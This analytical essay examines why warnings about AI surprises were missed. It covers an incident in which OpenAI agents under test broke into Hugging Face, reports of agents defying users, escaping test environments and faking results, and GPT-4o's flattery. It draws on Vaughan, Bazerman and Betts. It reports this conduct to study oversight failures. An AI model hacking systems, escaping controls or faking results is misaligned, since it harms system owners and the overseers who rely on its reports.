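In the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reported. METR counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had defied their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

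### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents happened because the company had lacked sufficient controls to catch such behaviour and its models had improved faster than it expected. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) contrasts this with the view of many security experts that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents.

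The experts explain the missed warnings better than OpenAI does. Faster progress may explain why OpenAI's barriers failed, but not why one group of responders knew about a message board that the next group's leaders had not heard of. OpenAI also had reason to expect fast progress in hacking, since public tests had shown it for months. OpenAI's explanation is stronger for the agents' teamwork, which had little precedent.

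Others objected to how OpenAI told the story. Its first announcement credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. That was true of the alarm on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier, and OpenAI did not mention the warnings of May and June. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence.

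An early announcement is bound to be incomplete, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement within a day of finding it. Most of the facts critics now use against the company come from the August reports. OpenAI's decision to stay silent about the wiki is harder to defend, because the company had already promised to share what it had learned from Hugging Face.

### New rules for alarms and disclosure

OpenAI's monitors now alert researchers and security engineers directly. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff on call let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, a decision the new rule would require them to justify. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first steps to stop the tests. The rule will cause some unnecessary stops, and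 OpenAI will have to resist relaxing it after repeated false alarms.

For disclosure, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six cases. Misalignment here means that a model acts against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Fried and Sabin describe the procedure. Any employee can report a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it in one of three groups:

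- **Ready for disclosure**: OpenAI publishes the case within six business days.
- **Minor investigation**: It publishes within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation**: Publication takes longer. This group will generally include complex cases that involve other organisations.

Employees who think OpenAI should publish a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them. Security or legal obligations can delay the details, but OpenAI may issue a short notice first.

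OpenAI admitted that without a system its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Forlini also noted that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases. The short deadlines do not cover the cases that matter most to outsiders, since complex incidents like those at Hugging Face and Medicare would probably fall into the third group. A publishing deadline also cannot speed up the discovery of an incident, and most of OpenAI's delay in the wallet case came before discovery.

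OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for minor cases, since the code may not cover a model that posts notes on an abandoned wiki, but it is much weaker for a break-in at a government portal.

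OpenAI also had internal rules for handling such events. By 28 May, within days of the first sighting of the message board, its *Frontier Governance Framework* contained sections on detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders. Those rules could not help while the people who had seen the board did not treat it as an incident.

METR wants AI companies to track all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's reviewers at OpenAI could not run the model that caused most of the trouble, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the intrusion.

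## Which failures of judgement and organisation recur?

Nine mistakes, five of judgement and four of organisation, account for most of what went wrong across the cases. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, so that surprise came mainly from how the company handled information. The forecasters who expected to wait until 2035 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no such observation to pass on, and their error was one of judgement.

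The table lists the mistakes that seem to have mattered most in each case. Hindsight bias affects this sorting too, because anyone doing it already knows the outcomes.

| Case | Failures of judgement | Failures of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Judging by how hard Go felt; relying on old games | Evidence kept secret |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Relying on the last model tried | None clear |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Relying on the last model tried | None clear |
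| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Taking good ratings for good behaviour | Warning reached no one with authority; evidence split |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Leaving an old view of China unrevised | None clear |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Taking good ratings for good behaviour | Good results overrode testers' doubts |
| Virology test, 2025 | Judging by how hard the test felt | None clear |
| Novices in a laboratory, 2025 | Taking test scores for a practical effect | None clear |
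| Coding agents, 2025–26 | Relying on the last model tried; ignoring the trend | None clear |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Dismissing test scores; discounting the source | No one charged with watching; evidence split |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 2026 | Dismissing reports of cheating on tests | Warning reached no one with authority; evidence split |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Judging by how hard the problem felt; leaving forecasts unrevised | Evidence kept secret |

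Organisational failures appear mostly in the companies' own incidents. This may be partly because OpenAI published post-mortems, while outsiders know little about what investment analysts told one another in the month before DeepSeek's app became popular.

### Failures of judgement

People often judge how soon AI will do something by how hard the task feels to them. Go specialists did this when they thought a win over a professional was ten years away, and so did those who reasoned from 167 years of failed attempts on the Riemann hypothesis. People can also underestimate a task's difficulty this way. Virologists, who knew laboratory work well, expected far more beginners to succeed at it than did. Trends are usually a better guide, though people can extrapolate them too far. Respondents to the 2025 survey, for example, forecast a higher score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified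 than AI reached.

A related mistake is to rely on the last model one tried. Andrej Karpathy dismissed coding agents in October 2025, two months before newer ones changed his mind, and Lee Sedol judged AlphaGo by games that were five months old. It is easy to estimate how quickly such an impression goes out of date. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every d months, an impression formed t months ago is too low by a factor of:

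2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months and 8-fold in a year. The virology forecast was wrong for a different reason. The latest models already outscored most virologists when the experts predicted that this would take more than five years, so the experts would have forecast better by trying a current model and basing their predictions on it.

Some forecasters noticed the news but left their old forecasts in place. The Metaculus estimate of when AI would settle a Millennium problem moved later even as AI was winning olympiad golds and disproving an Erdős conjecture. Frequent revision keeps forecasts from going stale, but it doesn't prevent overreaction. Ajeya Cotra replaced her January 2026 forecast for coding agents after seven weeks, but her new guess was further from November's result than the old one.

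People misjudged test scores in two ways. Biosecurity experts treated a high virology score as a sign that AI could do nearly everything else. Financial officials seem to have taken little notice of two years of rising hacking scores. Neither error arose with the Riemann proof, because once a computer has checked a proof, there is no further practical effect to argue about.

The last of these mistakes is to discount a warning because its source has something to gain. Some people doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos for this reason, although the British government's tests supported much of it. Such doubts are often sensible, since what company leaders predict has usually happened later than they said. But a self-interested warning is still evidence unless the company would have been just as likely to issue it if it were false. Investors made the opposite error with DeepSeek when they read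 more into its figure for one training run than the company had claimed.

### Failures of organisation

Some warnings never reached anyone who could act on them. A user complained on a support forum about Microsoft's rude chatbot nearly three months before the launch, and the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage had not heard about the message board that a team there saw in May. With GPT-4o, the people who approved the update knew that expert testers had doubts, so better communication alone would not have been enough.

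They released it because the measurable results were good. User ratings similarly reassured Microsoft. Numbers like these are easier to defend in a meeting than a tester's feeling that something is slightly off, but both companies were measuring approval rather than good behaviour. Good scores don't explain the missed warnings at OpenAI in 2026, when the staff on call did not think the test needed to stop.

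Evidence was also often divided or secret. Britain's AI Security Institute privately estimated that AI's hacking ability was growing much faster than the institute's published figure suggested. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first victory over a professional secret for three months, and Anthropic did not release the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Companies may have good reasons for secrecy, but it makes outsiders' forecasts worse. DeepSeek is the clearest exception, since it published its models and methods and still surprised the market.

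Even published evidence has little effect if nobody has the job of interpreting it. Apparently nobody in Britain had to work out what the Institute's hacking scores meant for banks. The Institute, which had been monitoring AI's abilities since 2023, shows that a government can assign such work.

### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can see a warning repeatedly and come to accept it. On 28 January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. She found from the records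 that NASA had instead consistently followed a clear procedure for such decisions.

Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Vaughan's *System Effects* gives three reasons why this did not alarm them. Some signals were mixed, as when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the damage occurred in circumstances that seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and the engineers took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

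Pressure to keep to the launch schedule made a thorough investigation less likely. NASA also had what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the seals, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for information and so adopted the engineers' view of the danger. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam in much the same way.

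OpenAI's handling of agents that cheated fits Vaughan's account well. The company judged an early case harmless in 2024, and over the next 22 months researchers reported many more that hurt nobody. The security alarm of 27 June 2026 was what Vaughan calls a routine signal, because an alarm about hacking is unsurprising during a hacking test. OpenAI later explained its silence about the posts on a German wiki by saying that such behaviour was familiar.

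Structural secrecy fits less well, because NASA's senior managers knew about the damaged seals and misjudged the risk, whereas the leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage had not heard of the message board. The forecasting errors do not fit at all, because nobody who predicted a distant date for the Riemann proof was taking a risk or relaxing a safety rule.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue more broadly that AI companies combine all the conditions that came before Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: commercial pressure, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight. They cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in every industry examined. This support is weaker than it sounds because researchers who set out to apply the concept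 are likely to choose organisations where it fits.

Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which is consistent with drifting standards, but Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". A company learning under difficult conditions might show the same signs. They suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. They leave this test to future work, though the revision histories are public and anyone could run it.

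### Bazerman and Watkins's predictable surprises

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins gave a more general account of neglected warnings in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* restates their definition of a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already knew everything they needed to anticipate it. The article's opening summary uses a looser definition, in which the information only had to be available.

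Bazerman attributes such surprises to psychological, organisational and political causes. People are too optimistic, care too little about the future, prefer the harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting, and ignore dangers they haven't seen for themselves. Organisations divide information between departments and give nobody responsibility for prevention. Leaders get no credit for averting a disaster that the public never knew was possible, and industries that would lose from action lobby against it. Preventing a surprise requires recognising the threat, giving it priority and then mobilising resources against it. His article is mainly about climate change, which he compares with the attacks of 11 September 2001. He estimates that sealing every airliner's cockpit door beforehand would have cost about $1 billion and prevented the attacks.

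GPT-4o's flattery fits the strict definition. OpenAI had a rule that its models should avoid sycophancy, its staff knew the research on it, and testers had raised doubts. The company recognised the problem but gave it too little priority to build a test for it. Mythos fits only the looser definition. Central bankers could have read the Institute's figures, but little suggests that they did, so they failed to recognise the problem. The intrusion at Hugging Face does not fit the strict definition, because OpenAI's leaders did not have all the evidence that its staff had. The Riemann proof fits neither definition, because nobody had it until four days before the announcement.

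The response to Mythos also supports Bazerman's point about vivid events. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director became more involved after the announcement. Years of test scores had apparently prompted less involvement.

The theory's weakness is that too many events can count as predictable. Bazerman accepts that nobody could have known that terrorists would use four aircraft to attack New York and Washington, but he counts the attacks as predictable because the gaps in airline security were well known. By that standard, almost every case in the table would qualify. A warning about the general kind of event may justify a cheap precaution, such as a stronger cockpit door. But a bank could not have used such a warning to predict when Mythos would arrive, and a mathematician could not have used one to predict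 which conjecture would be settled next.

### Betts and inevitable failure

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubted that reorganisation could prevent intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. He blamed most major failures more on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, than on analysts who miss the relevant facts. The usual remedies, such as appointing someone to argue the opposite case, either demand time that leaders don't have or create new problems.

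After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, reformers proposed six changes to Israeli intelligence, including a special adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. In his notes, Betts matched each proposal with an arrangement the United States had already tried, but American intelligence had still failed to foresee the same war.

GPT-4o fits Betts's argument, because the people in charge heard the doubts and overruled them. The Hugging Face case fits it less well, because OpenAI's leaders could not dismiss a report that had never reached them, and better organisation can make sure that such reports arrive. Betts's pessimism is also more convincing for single incidents than for trends like the one in AI's time horizons. He wrote about enemies who hide their plans, but nobody was trying to hide this trend, and METR measured it again with each new model, so forecasters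 had many chances to check and correct their views.

Failures may still become rarer. In a later book, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), Betts wrote that even "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", and he recommended small changes over radical ones. He warned that improving one part of a system tends to damage another. OpenAI's new rule about when staff should pause a run after an alarm is one such small change.

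### The warnings that came before nothing

All these cases are in the table because something surprising happened, which is the best reason to doubt any lesson drawn from them. The same signs may often appear when no surprise follows. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that colleagues brought him, and reputedly said, "I was only wrong twice." A historian who studied only 1914 and 1939 would conclude that the colleagues were right, because those cases leave out the some 45 years in which they were wrong.

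False alarms also change how people treat the next warning. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and by October the army's chief of staff, who had been wrong in the spring, could no longer persuade his colleagues.

Successful warnings are just as easy to overlook. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo points out that "a non-event attracts no attention", and that people can rarely prove a forecast averted a disaster. Vaughan similarly notes that NASA's reforms after Challenger may have prevented mistakes that nobody counted once Columbia was lost.

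Suppose companies release 100 models and five go badly wrong. Suppose also that testers had felt uneasy about four of those five, and about 19 of the 95 that caused no trouble.

| | Went wrong | Caused no trouble | Share that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Testers satisfied | 1 | 76 | 1.3% |

An investigator who looked only at the five failures would find that testers had warned about four of them, and might call the company reckless. Yet 83% of all the warnings were false alarms. The warnings were still useful, because a release that worried testers was about 13 times as likely to go wrong as one that didn't. The objection therefore shows only that nobody can judge the value of warnings from the failures alone. OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

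To find out, researchers would have to choose the sample before knowing the outcomes, for example by including every major release by the leading companies over three years. They would need records of doubts and alarms from the time, including those before uneventful releases, and a fixed rule for what counts as a warning. Whoever grades the warnings should not know what happened next, because Fischhoff's experiments showed that people can't ignore such knowledge. The sample would also have to be large, because if 5% of releases go wrong, it takes about 400 to collect 20 failures. Companies hold most of these records, so the study would depend on their cooperation.

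The objection is much weaker against the findings about forecasters. The organisers of the 2022 tournament, the 2025 survey and the Metaculus contest wrote their questions before anyone knew the answers, and they scored the unsurprising results along with the surprising ones. The tendency to underestimate benchmark scores is therefore well established. The evidence for the four organisational failures is weaker because it comes from a handful of incidents that somebody chose to investigate.

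### What might help

Routine trend baselines have the best evidence. Forecasters would first write down what the current trend implies, then explain any departure from it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules of this sort. In spring 2026, the median expert's forecast for coding agents implied progress at about half the recent rate. With a written baseline, the experts would have had to explain why they expected a slowdown. The method takes almost no effort, but it needs a measured quantity, and METR nearly ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. It would not have predicted Bing's threats or the message board, and there seems to be no study of whether organisations that use baselines prepare earlier.

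Forecasts registered before a model is trained or tested are useful because nobody can adjust them afterwards. In the best example, Active Site's laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters predicted the result in advance, so readers could see who was wrong and by how much. Some of the forecasters then lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Forecasting before training would be harder. A company can predict a model's average error well, but Lourie and colleagues found that scores on most particular tasks are much harder to predict. Forecasts of these scores would therefore often be wrong, but a record of the errors would show a company how reliable its expectations are.

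On a standing panel, the same experts make forecasts repeatedly, which should reduce the problem of stale answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first surveys. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report wide disagreement, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

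AI solved one of the problems within about a year. Spread evenly over 15 years, the median expert's forecast implies a 6% chance in any one year. The equivalent figure is at least 10% for the most confident quarter of experts and at most 2% for the least confident quarter, so the timing surprised even the optimists. One question can't show which experts are best, but a panel can identify them over dozens of questions and give them more weight. Changing the mix of professions probably wouldn't help, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers.

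Government testing before release has produced good measurements, but there is little evidence that it has prevented harm. Britain's Institute tracked the rise in hacking skills well, but its results did not prepare the banks. The United States expanded its own testing in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House decided not to publish the voluntary framework it would use to evaluate models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). It also makes it difficult for outsiders to judge whether the tests work. Government testing before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing its agents when they escaped.

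Rules for reporting incidents would help when evidence is scattered across teams and companies. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying two American aviation bodies. One lets staff report errors anonymously and without blame, and the other investigates accidents independently of the industry and its regulator and publishes its findings in full. Their argument relies on similarities between the aviation and AI industries, and they do not measure how many accidents either body has prevented. OpenAI's own framework has already revealed more cases, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it rises both when detection improves and when behaviour gets worse. Reporting rules also work only if staff recognise incidents, and the people who first saw OpenAI's message board did not recognise it as one.

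The newest remedy, a set of commitments that the leading American developers signed with the White House in September 2026, has no results yet. The commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes them as self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The control standards are not due until January, so the companies will choose their auditors before settling some of what the auditors should check. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding".

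Companies have a mixed record on an earlier promise. Sixteen eventually signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House introduced in 2023. On a detailed checklist of what they had publicly done by the end of 2024, OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored 13%. Some companies evidently take such promises seriously, but even OpenAI later released the flattering version of GPT-4o and missed the warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

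How much the auditors achieve will depend largely on their independence and access. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw. NASA had an external safety panel before its accidents, but Vaughan found that it inspected too rarely to stop the drift. The commission that investigated Challenger called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over every NASA centre. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on money from the programmes they were supposed to check. The agency hired more safety staff after the accident, then cut them as successful flights accumulated.
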